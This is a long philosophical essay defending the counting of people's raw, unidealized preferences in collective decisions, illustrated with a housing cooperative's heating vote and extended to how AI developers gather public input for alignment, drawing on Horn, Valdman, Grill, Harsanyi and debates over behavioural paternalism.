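# The Democratic Case for Counting People's Preferences as They Are

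## Three kinds of preference that a vote or an AI system could count

Aggregation is combining many people's preferences into one collective decision by a fixed rule, as in a national election or a show of hands at a tenants' meeting. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, began with Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France, and most of its famous results are about which voting methods treat people equally and which run into contradictions. People also disagree about which preferences a rule should count. A group can count what its members want today, what they want after discussing the matter, or what somebody estimates they would want if they knew more. The democratic case for counting people's preferences as they are is the case for counting what they want today.

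The mathematics of voting does not settle which kind of preference to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lays out the simplest setting, in which each member of a group votes +1 for one option or −1 for the other, and an aggregation rule turns every possible list of votes into a decision. Majority rule adds up the votes and decides by the sign of the total. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and moves with the votes when people change their minds. None of these conditions concerns how voters reached their decisions. A vote counts the same whether the member spent a month reading or decided in the queue. A planner could also replace members' votes with better-informed ones and apply majority rule to the replacements without breaking any of May's conditions.

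### Preference, choice and judgement

Suppose Ana belongs to a housing cooperative that has to decide how its members pay for heating. Rule A splits the building's bill equally between the flats, and rule B charges each flat by its meter. Ana favours A because she thinks that her corner flat loses a lot of heat and that a metered bill would be high.

Ana favours rule A over rule B, and this is a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "Ana prefers A to B". The evaluation is comparative, so she may dislike both rules and still prefer one. It is also subjective, so she can hold it without claiming that A is better from everybody's point of view. Her belief about the corner flat, however, is a judgement, a view about a matter of fact that checking the meter could show to be false.

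A choice is an action. In *Respect for what?*, the philosopher Grill counts any action as a choice if the person believes she could have acted otherwise. He gives the example of a vegetarian who prefers hummus but chooses beef by picking up the wrong wrap. In John Stuart Mill's older example, a man chooses to cross an unsafe bridge but has no wish to fall into the river. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not followed him, and his definition misses the difference between what the vegetarian chose and what she prefers. Similarly, if Ana misreads the ballot paper and ticks B, she has chosen B while preferring A.

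For voting, the line between preference and judgement matters more. Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely than not to be right about a factual question, and voters err independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. This argument applies to judgements, because it needs a fact for the majority to be right about. There is such a fact when the cooperative asks which rule would burn less gas, but when it asks which rule the members want, even an ill-informed answer correctly reports what the person wants. Most real ballots, including Ana's, mix preference and judgement, and much of the disagreement over raw preferences is about how much of a vote is judgement.

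### Raw, deliberated and counterfactual preferences

A raw preference is what a person wants now, as she expresses it in words or by voting, with no correction for ignorance, haste or influence. Ana's raw preference is for A, even if it rests on a mistake about her flat.

A deliberated preference is what a person actually wants after receiving information and discussing the question with others. Suppose Ana spends an evening discussing the choice with her neighbours. She sees the meter readings and finds that her flat uses less heat than average, so B would save her money. She also hears from a retired man on the ground floor who is at home all day and whose bill would nearly double under B. She still prefers A, but now for his sake.

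A counterfactual preference is an estimate of what a person would want if she were informed or had reflected. Suppose Ana skips the evening. The cooperative's manager looks at members with flats like hers who do know their readings, finds that most of them favour B, and records Ana as favouring B. The estimate is reasonable, but it is wrong about how the evening would have affected her, because the meter readings contain nothing about the retired man. Ana would also find it hard to correct. If she objects that she prefers A, the manager can discount her objection because she has not seen the readings, which was the reason for making the estimate.

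Idealization is any procedure that replaces raw preferences with estimates like the manager's. Grill criticises the popular version, which imagines the person with full information and perfect rationality. He argues that there are endless facts she could learn, that many of them might change what she wants, and that someone who had learned them all could have little in common with the person one set out to respect. His narrower method keeps the preferences she already has, checks which of them could be satisfied together in the world as it is, and gives up the least intense ones until the rest fit. His example is Oedipus, who would rather marry Jocasta than anyone else and would rather marry anyone else than his mother. Jocasta is his mother, so he has to give up one of the two preferences. Ana wants rule A and also wants a low bill, and on the true readings she cannot have both. Grill's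 method would keep the stronger preference, and nobody would have to imagine an informed Ana. This still corrects her preferences, though, and somebody has to find out how much she cares about each.

### One public, different winners

The whole cooperative, again with invented figures, has 100 members. In a straightforward vote, 55 favour A and 45 favour B. The cooperative also draws 20 members by lot for a minipublic, a small panel that studies and discusses the question, as in the deliberative polls that Fishkin (2018) describes. Afterwards, 12 of the 20 favour B. Finally, a statistician models how the members would vote if all of them were informed, and estimates that 47% would vote for A.

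| What the cooperative counts | For A | For B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw preferences of all 100 members | 55% | 45% | A |
| Deliberated preferences of the panel of 20 | 40% | 60% | B |
| Counterfactual preferences of all 100 members | 47% | 53% | B |

Nobody has cheated or miscounted, but the two results for B are less certain than they look. If the full hundred would have split evenly after deliberating, a random panel of 20 would still show 12 or more for B about 23% of the time. If the model overstated B's support by a little over three points, A would win. The raw count has no such margin of error because it doesn't infer some members' preferences from those of others. But some of the 55 may be as wrong about their flats as Ana is.

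Suppose the panel started with the same split as the whole cooperative, 11 for A and 9 for B, and three of A's supporters switched to B during the discussion. If all 100 members now vote, and the other 80 have not changed their minds, A wins by 52 to 48. B wins only if the cooperative assumes that everyone would have reached the panel's final split of 12 to 8. That split records the deliberated preferences of the 20 people on the panel, but it is a counterfactual for the 80 who stayed at home.

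### Final word, default, or one input

People who defend counting raw preferences may be making claims of quite different strength, and an argument for the weaker claim can provide no support for the stronger one.

The ambitious claim is that raw preferences alone should settle the decision. On this view, the cooperative adopts A, and the panel and the model are irrelevant. Grill attributes a view with this structure to the economist Robert Sugden, who grants that people's choices often reveal no coherent preferences but holds that public policy should respect those choices anyway.

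A more moderate claim is that raw preferences are the default, and that anyone who wants to depart from them must justify doing so. Voting theory models this with lopsided supermajority rules, under which one option stands unless a large majority, such as two thirds, votes for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these rules to the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. If the cooperative had agreed beforehand that a panel could overturn the members' vote by two thirds, B would have needed 14 of the panel's 20 votes. It got 12, so A would stand. If a bare majority of the panel had been enough, B would have won, so calling raw preferences the default settles little until someone also sets the burden of proof.

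The weakest claim is that raw preferences are one input among several. Grill holds something like this about individuals. He thinks choices, actual preferences and informed preferences all deserve some respect, so even a colleague who rightly swaps the vegetarian's beef wrap for a hummus one overrides something that deserves respect. He doubts that any principle fixes the balance between them, but a group that has to announce a winner must settle it. Suppose the cooperative takes a weighted average of the three figures for A, giving some weight to the raw vote and splitting the rest equally between the panel and the model. A wins if the raw vote carries more than about 57% of the weight and loses if it carries less, so with figures this close, whoever sets the weights decides whether the raw vote prevails.

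### Why the question now arises for AI

Developers of AI systems face the cooperative's problem on a much larger scale. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish value-setting, which is deciding which values or rules developers will train an AI system to follow, from the technical problem of building them into the system. A company that offers one chatbot in many countries has to decide how it handles political argument or sexual content for many users who disagree about both. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that because no moral theory commands general agreement, the task is to find a fair way of selecting principles. Developers do not avoid this problem by leaving it to the training process. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons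 of its answers. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, points out that when those comparisons reflect conflicting views, the objective the model learns is already an aggregate of them.

Developers could consult people in any of the three ways. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries gave raw preferences by ranking candidate answers to sensitive prompts without group discussion. For Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people in India and the United States deliberated about systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Gabriel discusses the counterfactual proposal that an AI do what a person would want if she were rational and informed, and observes that this puts a corrective filter over the preferences people actually show. The developer must also decide how much weight to give the answers. OpenAI treated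 its participants' rankings as one input alongside its safety policy and practical constraints, adopting some of the resulting proposals and setting others aside.

### What the thesis does not claim

A defender of raw preferences does not have to think they are wise. Ana may be wrong about her flat, and the defender can tell her so at the meeting. The thesis is about whose view settles the question, not whether people benefit from getting what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people believe well-being consists in the satisfaction of just any preference. So the thesis can still hold even though people's expressed preferences can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out in discussing AI. The paper concludes that preferences are evidence about how an AI should behave but not the final standard. If that is right,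 raw preferences should not have the final word, but they can still count as one input.

Some of the evidence used against raw preferences shows only a gap between what people say they want and what they choose. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers should not align AI with aggregated preferences, partly because people say they want accuracy and honesty and then reward answers that flatter them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found a similar gap. Users requested truthfulness more than any other value, yet they sometimes picked the answers with more errors. A developer who follows the stated wish for truthfulness is still following a raw preference and does not need to estimate what anyone would want after reflection.

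The thesis is also compatible with discussion. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) compared people's preferences before and after deliberative polls and found that they had moved closer to single-peakedness, a pattern in which people broadly agree on how the options line up, say from left to right, even if they disagree about which is best. This protects a group against majority cycles, in which one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x. A defender of raw preferences can welcome that. If all 100 members of the cooperative discuss the heating and then vote, whatever they want that evening is their raw preference, and the defender counts it. The defender would object if only 20 members had discussed it and somebody proposed to count the other 80 as though they had taken part.

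## Respect for persons as a reason to count preferences as they are

If the cooperative counted the 80 members who stayed at home as though they had joined the discussion, some of them would probably object that somebody else had spoken in their name, even if they liked the result. This objection is different from the complaint that rule B costs too much. Philosophers usually explain it by appealing to respect, which Grill distinguishes from care. Caring about Ana means being concerned with how well her life goes, whereas respecting her means treating what she chooses or prefers as a reason for acting. A manager who changes her vote to B because B would lower her bill may care about her a great deal without respecting her choice.

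### The argument in premises

In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Each member of a group is an equal source of claims on what the group decides.
2. To count, in a member's place, a view that she does not hold is to deny her that standing.
3. So a public procedure should count the view that she states.

Few democrats reject the first premise, but it is surprisingly hard to defend. People differ in intelligence, in knowledge and in how carefully they think, so an equality based on any of these would come in degrees. The philosopher Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, turns to a postulate that Everett Hall proposed in 1943. It holds that whatever an individual freely chooses is good because she chose it, and is as good as anything else that anyone freely chooses, leaving aside the consequences of the choice. Hall thought that inequalities of mind or money, however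 large, have no bearing on the goodness of what people choose. He called the postulate an article of faith, so it will not persuade anyone who lacks that faith. It is also stronger than the argument needs, because Ana can have an equal claim to be counted even if her ticking rule A does not make it good.

Carter (2011) argues in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* that respecting people means treating them as "opaque", attending only to their outward features as agents without judging their inner qualities. Carter was writing about what egalitarians should try to equalize, but applying his argument to voting takes only a short further step. An official who treats voters as opaque counts each ballot without asking how good the thinking behind it was.

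The argument depends mostly on the second premise. It rules out the manager's estimate, which put Ana down as a supporter of B. But the same premise is a reason against the conclusion when the view a person states differs from the one she holds. If Ana misreads the ballot paper and ticks B, an official who counts the tick counts a view she does not hold. Horn's account provides an answer. He says an individual vote is correct if the voter understands the voting rule and her vote accurately reflects her attitudes at the time. By that standard Ana's tick is a mistake, and the natural remedy is a clearer ballot paper or a second one, so that she makes the correction herself.

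Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. David Estlund, a leading defender of the view that democracy is valuable partly because it tends to reach good decisions, has pointed out that flipping a fair coin also treats all voters equally, by giving each of them no weight. A coin flip also doesn't attribute to anyone a preference she hasn't expressed. Horn replies that a self-governing people is obliged to ensure that its policies reflect what its citizens say they want, which a coin flip cannot do. This seems right, but it adds the premise that a person's standing includes having the outcome depend on what she wants. To accept that premise, someone who doubted that the cooperative should follow its members' wishes would have to accept much of what she doubted.

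It is also unclear why respect for a person should extend to her preferences. Noggle (1999), in *Kantian Respect and Particular Persons*, observes that a person may have an overdrawn bank account, a hangover and an obnoxious dog, and that others can respect her without promoting any of them. On Noggle's reading, Kant holds that we owe respect to a person's capacity to set ends for herself, and that some of this respect carries over to the ends she sets. A desire that she merely finds in herself has no claim to this respect until she has examined and adopted it. A Kantian can therefore accept the first premise and still ask where a preference came from.

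### Horn's case for counting wishes

Horn argues against epistemic democracy, the theory that elections are valuable mainly because they are good at finding correct policies. Its defenders often rely on Condorcet's result about majorities and factual questions. Horn does not dispute the mathematics, but he argues that the theory is wrong about what voters are doing. He wants to revive an older view, which he calls voluntarist or aggregative, that an election is a way for a population to ask for what it wants and get it. Each vote reports one preference and counts once, whether or not the voter deliberated, studied the question or considered the common good.

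Horn's main objection is that epistemic democrats fail to preserve self-government. If votes matter as evidence about which policy is best, what people want is at most a clue, and even a unanimous public can be wrong about what its government should do. Anyone who found a better source of evidence would have no reason to keep holding elections. Horn suspects that if the theorems about majorities failed, a consistent epistemic democrat would have to hand power to the wise.

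Horn makes the same complaint about compromises. Elizabeth Anderson, using the example of pollution, proposed that citizens decide which problems belong on the public agenda, while policies are judged by whether they work. Horn asks us to suppose that people want public buildings to be cooler, and environmental scientists conclude that this is a bad thing to want. He argues that if the scientists may correct the public about means because they know better, nothing stops them from correcting it about what matters too. He draws this conclusion too quickly, because Anderson can say that expertise about the effects of cooling is not expertise about how much comfort is worth. A government could respect that distinction even if some experts wanted to ignore it. Still, Horn has found a weakness. The distinction holds only if citizens' wishes have an authority that doesn't come from their being right,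 and he accuses epistemic democrats of leaving this authority out.

Horn also argues that ballots ask voters which option they would prefer, and that nobody has ever been asked which candidate will produce the greatest total well-being over the next four years. But many ballot papers only list names, and others have questions that sound more like requests for a judgement. In 2016 British voters were asked whether the United Kingdom *should* remain a member of the European Union. A voter could read that wording as a question about her own wishes or about what would be best for the country.

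### Arguing as if there were something to get right

Epistemic democrats reply that people argue about politics as though one side could be mistaken, not as though it were a matter of taste, like a favourite colour. Hélène Landemore, whom Horn quotes at length, asks why politicians would campaign with reasons if no option were truly better than another, and why a government would post a 300-page constitution to its citizens before a referendum.

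Horn answers that campaigners give voters reasons why they might enjoy one state of affairs more than another, and that such lobbying can reasonably take 300 pages. This explains much campaigning, but it fits less well with what people say when an argument has changed their minds. Someone who supported the death penalty because she thought it deterred murder, and then sees evidence that it does not, will usually say that she was wrong before. On Horn's account, her earlier vote was correct because it matched her attitude on the day. He can add that she was wrong about deterrence and right about what she wanted, but then her vote rested at least partly on a belief that could be false.

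The respect argument can survive this, because it does not depend on Horn's claim that votes have little to do with truth. Even if there is a right answer about the death penalty, it may still be disrespectful to replace a citizen's answer with the one she would give if she knew more. It would be disrespectful to do this to a juror, even though her job is to find the facts, and a judge who disagrees with her does not get to fill in her verdict. So the second premise applies to judgements as well as to wishes. The defender must concede, though, that if there is a right answer, other people have an interest in the group's reaching it, and equal respect for voters has to compete with that interest.

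Respect for voters' preferences competes most strongly with other considerations when a decision places its heaviest burden on someone other than the voters. Ronald Dworkin held that residents can decide whether to build a sports centre or a road by counting preferences, because the right answer depends on what they want. He thought the choice between executing murderers and trying to rehabilitate them was different in kind. Horn does not think the kind of issue changes what an election is for. But he concedes that equality among voters does not rule out every kind of majority tyranny, and that a decent system of government may need further principles that cannot be derived from democracy, such as a right to leave the country. He says we should expect a cruel but thoroughly democratic people to produce an unpleasant place to live. His position is consistent, but his theory identifies the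 democratic decision without settling whether anyone ought to carry it out.

### The hypnotized reader, the painter and the addict

Valdman (2007) raises a more awkward objection, while agreeing that respect for persons requires the state to respect what they want. *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences* argues that the state has an obligation to help its citizens satisfy their preferences, and that this obligation is quite strong, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. The obligation does not depend on the idea that people are better off when they get what they want. But it covers only autonomous preferences, those that are a person's own in the relevant sense. Valdman argues that the same thing makes a preference autonomous and worthy of respect.

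In Valdman's examples, Jim likes detective fiction because a hypnotist made him like it, while Mary wants to be a painter and nothing about how she came to want this is suspicious. Valdman thinks the state has a reason to help Mary that it does not have in Jim's case. To check that this judgment does not simply rank painting above detective fiction, we can suppose that Jim and Mary want the same thing but came to want it in these different ways. The unwilling addict in Harry Frankfurt's work on free will is moved by a craving he wishes he did not have. A state that gave him the drug because he wanted it would hardly be showing him respect.

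The addict is less of a problem for raw preferences than he first appears. He craves the drug, but he might well vote for the city to pay for a treatment clinic, and an official who counted that vote would be counting his preference as he states it. Jim is a harder case because he sincerely likes detective fiction and has no other wish that conflicts with it. Suppose the town votes on whether its library should buy detective novels or biographies, and Jim votes for the novels. If the preference is not really his, the first two premises give no obvious reason to count it.

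If the town discards Jim's vote, he has no say in what his own library buys. If it counts him as a supporter of biographies because he used to prefer them, it counts something he no longer wants. Both options seem to add a second wrong to the hypnotist's. This suggests that Jim's claim to a vote does not depend on the quality of the preference he votes with. Valdman asks which preferences the state must help people satisfy, but an election also settles who decides. A defender can therefore accept everything Valdman says about Jim and still count his vote, but her reason must be respect for Jim rather than for his preference.

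That answer works for one hypnotized reader. But if the hypnotist had hypnotized ten thousand people, he would in effect have ten thousand and one votes. This would violate the first premise, that each person is an equal source of claims, and an official who counted every ballot as written would be helping one man control the library.

So the defender needs some account of what makes a preference a person's own, and philosophers disagree about that. Valdman discusses three kinds of theory, based on how the preference arose, whether it fits the rest of the person's character and values, and whether she has good reasons for it. Jim fails all three tests and Mary passes all three, which is why their cases are so clear. But if a voter supports a party because her parents did, her loyalty may fit everything else she believes and yet have arisen largely outside her control. Valdman holds that a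 person can inherit money without doing anything, but has to make a preference her own. Noggle would be readier to count the loyalty. He points out that most people never deliberately chose their devotion to their family, and many never chose their religion or moral outlook, though these are as much a part of them as anything they did choose. If we respected only deliberate choices, we would rank a person's decision about when to get a chocolate shake above a faith she never chose.

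### Respect in degrees

Grill respects all preferences to some degree, so he doesn't have to decide which ones to exclude, and he gives more weight to those that are informed and consistent with each other. He also respects choices, because he thinks we are partly our acting selves. For example, a person who breaks a vase that she could not have seen may still feel responsible for picking up the pieces. Respect for choices does not depend on getting people what they want. Grill imagines a customer who takes one of two identical hummus wraps and a colleague who swaps it for the other. The swap is slightly disrespectful even though the customer loses nothing. Respecting preferences can also conflict with promoting welfare. If a guest on a hike would rather borrow a fashionable jacket than a windproof one, her hosts have some reason to lend her the fashionable one, even though she will be cold.

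Grill would give some weight even to choices that other philosophers dismiss as involuntary, so on his view Jim's vote deserves some weight. He gives more weight to informed preferences, as a variation on Mill's bridge example shows. A man runs onto an unsafe bridge because he believes that crossing it is the only way to save his family, but in fact he cannot save them. He wants to save them more than he wants to live, so a bystander who added up his actual preferences by their strength would let him go. Grill finds that callous. Because the man's wish to save his family cannot be satisfied, Grill sets it aside and would have the bystander act on the man's wish to live.

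Most people would stop the man on the bridge. Grill reaches a more contentious conclusion about an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion and carries a card refusing one. Her choice and her actual preference both count against the transfusion. But Grill thinks her hope of living forever in a paradise on earth will never be satisfied, and without that hope her wish to recover may well outweigh her objection to blood. He concludes that doctors have some reason, though not necessarily a sufficient one, to give the transfusion against her choice. The method that justifies stopping the man therefore also requires a doctor to judge whether a religion is true.

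Applying this method to an election would be harder still. Grill measures the strength of a preference by what the person would give up to have it satisfied, and an ordinary ballot does not record that. A member who would sell her flat to avoid rule B and a member who decided by tossing a coin each cast one vote. Officials would have to find out how much each voter cared, which of her other wishes the decision affected, and which of those wishes could be satisfied. Grill also suggests an easier approach, in which societies try to bring choices and preferences into line beforehand, for instance through education that promotes critical thinking. The cooperative could, for example, send every member her meter reading a week before the vote.

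### Testing one person and testing millions

A defender of raw preferences can reply that a test of autonomy may suit a doctor with one patient and still be unfit for an electorate. The better reason is that a doctor's misjudgment mainly harms the patient, whereas an examiner who wrongly throws out a vote benefits the people who voted the other way. It is also impossible to take the life history of every voter, but that alone is a weak reason, because a state could test a sample or look only at suspicious cases.

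Suppose a million people vote on the library's purchases, 510,000 for detective novels and 490,000 for biographies, and nobody has hypnotized any of them. Examiners wrongly reject 10% of the votes for novels and 5% of the votes for biographies, perhaps because a taste for biographies sounds more considered. The novels now have 459,000 votes and the biographies 465,500, so the biographies win. If the examiners had wrongly rejected 10% on each side, the novels would still have won. Even a fairly accurate test can change a close result if its errors favor one side, and examiners are likely to find preferences like their own easier to recognize as autonomous.

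Some human rights law already weighs against testing voters. In 2013, the UN committee that monitors the treaty on the rights of persons with disabilities called on Hungary to recognize the right of all persons with disabilities to vote without any "capacity assessment" (UN Geneva, 2013). The committee also wanted accessible ballots and, for voters who asked, help from a person of their choice. It was concerned with who may vote, and a state could in principle let everyone vote and then discount some of the votes. But it would be odd to forbid officials to examine a voter's mind before she votes and allow them to do it afterwards.

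Carter's idea of opacity helps explain why a test can be acceptable in a clinic but objectionable at a polling station. Critics had objected that if respect forbids people to assess each other's capacities, it forbids much of ordinary life. Carter (2019) replied in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* with two versions of the idea. One requires opacity only between the state and its citizens. The other also requires it between individuals, but only about the basic capacities that make someone an agent, and holds the state to a stricter standard. Under either version, a friend can tell Ana that she has not thought hard enough about her heating, but an official counting her vote may have to keep that opinion to himself.

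However, this reply is only an objection to officials sorting voters by the quality of their preferences, so it leaves Valdman's principle standing. It also depends on comparing a faulty test with a supposedly safe raw count. If a hypnotist had moved 15,000 people from biographies to novels before the library vote, turning a 505,000 to 495,000 majority for biographies into a majority for novels, officials who counted the ballots as written would have declared the wrong winner. They could correct this without examining anybody's mind, provided they could show what the hypnotist had done. They could stop him, tell the public, undo the hypnosis if they knew how, and hold the vote again.

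## The case against correcting people for their own good

Ana votes against her own interest because she is wrong about her flat, not because anyone has hypnotised her. The manager who records her as favouring B can truthfully say that B would save her money. Overriding or correcting a person's choice for her own good is paternalism. Liberals have usually opposed it on the principle that each person is the best judge of her own interests, which John Stuart Mill defended on two separate grounds.

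One argument against correcting people is that they usually know their own situation best. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the people with a personal stake in a piece of business are generally the fittest to run it. Ana knows how cold she gets in the evening and what she would do with the money she saved, while an official would have to find out. The other argument is that people are entitled to make their own choices. Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, even if someone else could design one that is better in itself. On that view, Ana has a right to choose the wrong heating, just as she has a right to marry the wrong man. Evidence that people misjudge their bills weakens only the first argument.

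The political theorist Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, accepts the knowledge claim only as a generalization with exceptions. He argues that a person cannot be the only judge of her interests, because when Ana says that a warm flat is in her interest, she gives her neighbours a reason to help her. They can follow that reason only if they see for themselves why warmth matters to her, and then they can also judge whether she is right. The exceptions include people who lack the willpower to pursue a goal, who tend to decide that they never wanted it. People also assume that accidents happen to others, and they neglect the interests they will have in old age.

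Goodin thinks officials are free of these particular failings. They don't need to save face about someone else's diet, and a planner with accident statistics knows that accidents will happen to someone. But they may well have other failings, and Goodin relies on elections to remove officials who serve the public badly.

### Harsanyi's true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi tried to allow for people's mistakes while still treating their preferences as authoritative. His principle of preference autonomy holds that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for her. But he thought it absurd to give people's most unreasonable wants the same weight as their reasonable ones, so he distinguished between manifest and true preferences. Manifest preferences are those shown by a person's behaviour, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Harsanyi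 wanted society to satisfy people's true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the frame of mind best suited to rational choice.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B. Ron does not know that B is useless against his kind of infection and that A is the best treatment. He wants to get well, so a doctor can be confident that he would choose A if he knew the facts. The correction looks harmless because his goal is not in doubt. Yet Harsanyi acknowledges that what this later work calls an informed preference is a theoretical construct, so nobody can observe it. When someone's goal is in doubt, she has the same trouble correcting an estimate of her informed preference as Ana had correcting the manager's, because whatever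 she says shows only her manifest preference. Other people can then overrule her in the name of her own wants, which the principle was supposed to make the final test.

Each of Harsanyi's conditions gives officials another reason to overrule a voter. Ron lacks a fact that a doctor can look up, but it is much harder to tell whether someone is in the right frame of mind. If a widow votes against a road because it would run past her husband's grave, an official could treat her grief as an emotion that clouds her choice or as a perfectly good reason for it. Harsanyi also required preferences to be genuine. This excludes compulsive hand-washing, but also tastes that people only pretend to have because they are fashionable, and an official could put many political opinions in that category. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that the reasoning that led Harsanyi from actual to informed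 preferences would, if followed to the end, have led him to count happiness instead.

Harsanyi was less high-handed about drug addiction. He proposed to find out what the addict concludes after weighing the facts, and to accept the answer even if the addict decides to keep using drugs. The addict has thought this preference through and can state and defend it, whereas Ron's preference for A exists only in the doctor's estimate. Isaiah Berlin's warning about rulers who claim to act for people's "real" selves applies much more to the doctor's estimate than to the addict's conclusion.

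### How economists purify a preference

Behavioural economists, who study how people actually make decisions, have turned a similar idea into a method for making policy. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls it preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines how it works.

An economist who wants to correct people's choices for their own good starts with choices that are inconsistent. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, for example, asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The economist calls this discrepancy an error, since having just received a mug is no good reason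 to value it more than twice as highly. She then works out what people would have chosen without the error. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the approach in their book *Nudge*, describe this as what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Finally, she recommends whatever policy gives people what they would have chosen, so that they end up better off by their own standards.

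The problem is in moving from the second step to the third. Even if the students' valuations are evidence of a mistake, they don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

A puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais makes the same gap exact. People choose first between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many take the certain $500,000 the first time and the chance of the larger prize the second time. Expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice under risk, values a gamble by multiplying the utility *u* of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies

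u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.89 × u(500,000),

and therefore 0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000). The second choice implies the reverse. To satisfy the theory a person has to change one of the two choices, but either change would do.

The statistician Leonard Savage made the same pair of choices, which violate his own axioms. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes on a hundred lottery tickets, decided that he preferred the safer option both times, and felt that he had corrected an error. Savage did this reflecting himself and may have been right about his own preferences, but someone else who went through the same exercise might have settled on the riskier option both times. An economist who changed the second choice for everybody who answers as Savage first did would be guessing what each of them would decide after reflection.

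Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker have proposed a formula for correcting people's stated preferences. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient would take the patient's earlier answers about risky treatments, estimate how far they depart from expected utility theory, and remove the departures. Applied to Allais's puzzle, the formula treats people as if they had misjudged the probabilities, even though the question states them. Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor might use the formula as a convenient way to tidy up patchy data, but reject the claim that the patient had the resulting preferences all along.

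Critics argue that correcting people for their own good assumes an inner rational agent, a perfectly coherent chooser whose choices are distorted by ordinary psychology. Psychologists have explained many of the ways people's choices shift with circumstances, but nobody has described the mental process that would produce the inner agent's preferences. Some economists may be thinking of the popular theory that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. But on that theory the slow system evolved later and mostly helps the fast one when it gets into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect the slow system to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

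### A diner with no hidden preference

Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, so she cannot avoid influencing them, and Sunstein and Thaler advise her to choose the arrangement that makes customers best off. Infante and colleagues describe one customer, Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front and would even pay a little extra for it.

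If the director discarded every choice that the display influenced, she would have none left from which to infer Joe's true preference. She could put the two dishes side by side and see which he takes, but that would be a third choice, made in a third arrangement, and she would have no more reason to treat it as his true preference than the other two.

She could also imagine Joe without his limitations, a figure Infante and colleagues call SuperReasoner. He has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and more information may not settle that. If he has no decisive reason either way, he makes no mistake by following his inclination, which, like Joe's,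 is to take what is at the front. He might resolve always to take the fruit, just to be consistent, but the director would learn nothing about Joe from that.

The director may still put the fruit at the front because it is healthier. That seems sensible, but she would be acting on her own view of what is good for Joe and could not claim to be acting on his.

This argument does not rule out corrections that can be checked against a standard outside the person's mind. Infante and colleagues accept that households make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for identical energy, since it is safe to assume they would rather pay less. Ana's case is partly like this, because the meter can show that she is wrong about her own bill, though it cannot show that she is wrong to care about the retired man's bill.

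### The economists' reply

Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* loosely paraphrases Sunstein as answering that people's errors are so obvious, and the harm so clear, that policy need not wait for a definition of error. Sunstein's *Behavioral welfare economics* likewise looks for a principle that people can accept while disagreeing about the foundations. That may be good enough for Ron's pneumonia, but it works less well for fuel-economy rules for cars, one of Sunstein's own favourite policies. He defends them on the ground that buyers neglect running costs even when a label shows them. Sugden asks whether the buyers agree that they have neglected anything. Most people will admit that they do not read the small print of their insurance, and might gladly authorize a regulator to make the important clauses stand out, but car buyers who think they took fuel into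 account have given no such authorization.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives a more careful answer, which he developed with Antonio Rangel. Their method sets aside choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options, and leaves any conflict among the remaining choices unresolved. Suppose Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have picked the red box, which contains apples. The method sets aside her choice of the yellow box. In his reply to Sugden, *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), Bernheim argues that this needs no inner agent, because it corrects only errors of fact or logic. The philosopher Johanna Thoma agrees in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) that the method withstands Sugden's criticism. It does so partly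 because it supports fewer conclusions. If Joe noticed both dishes, he understood his options, so the method would let both his choices stand and rank neither dish above the other.

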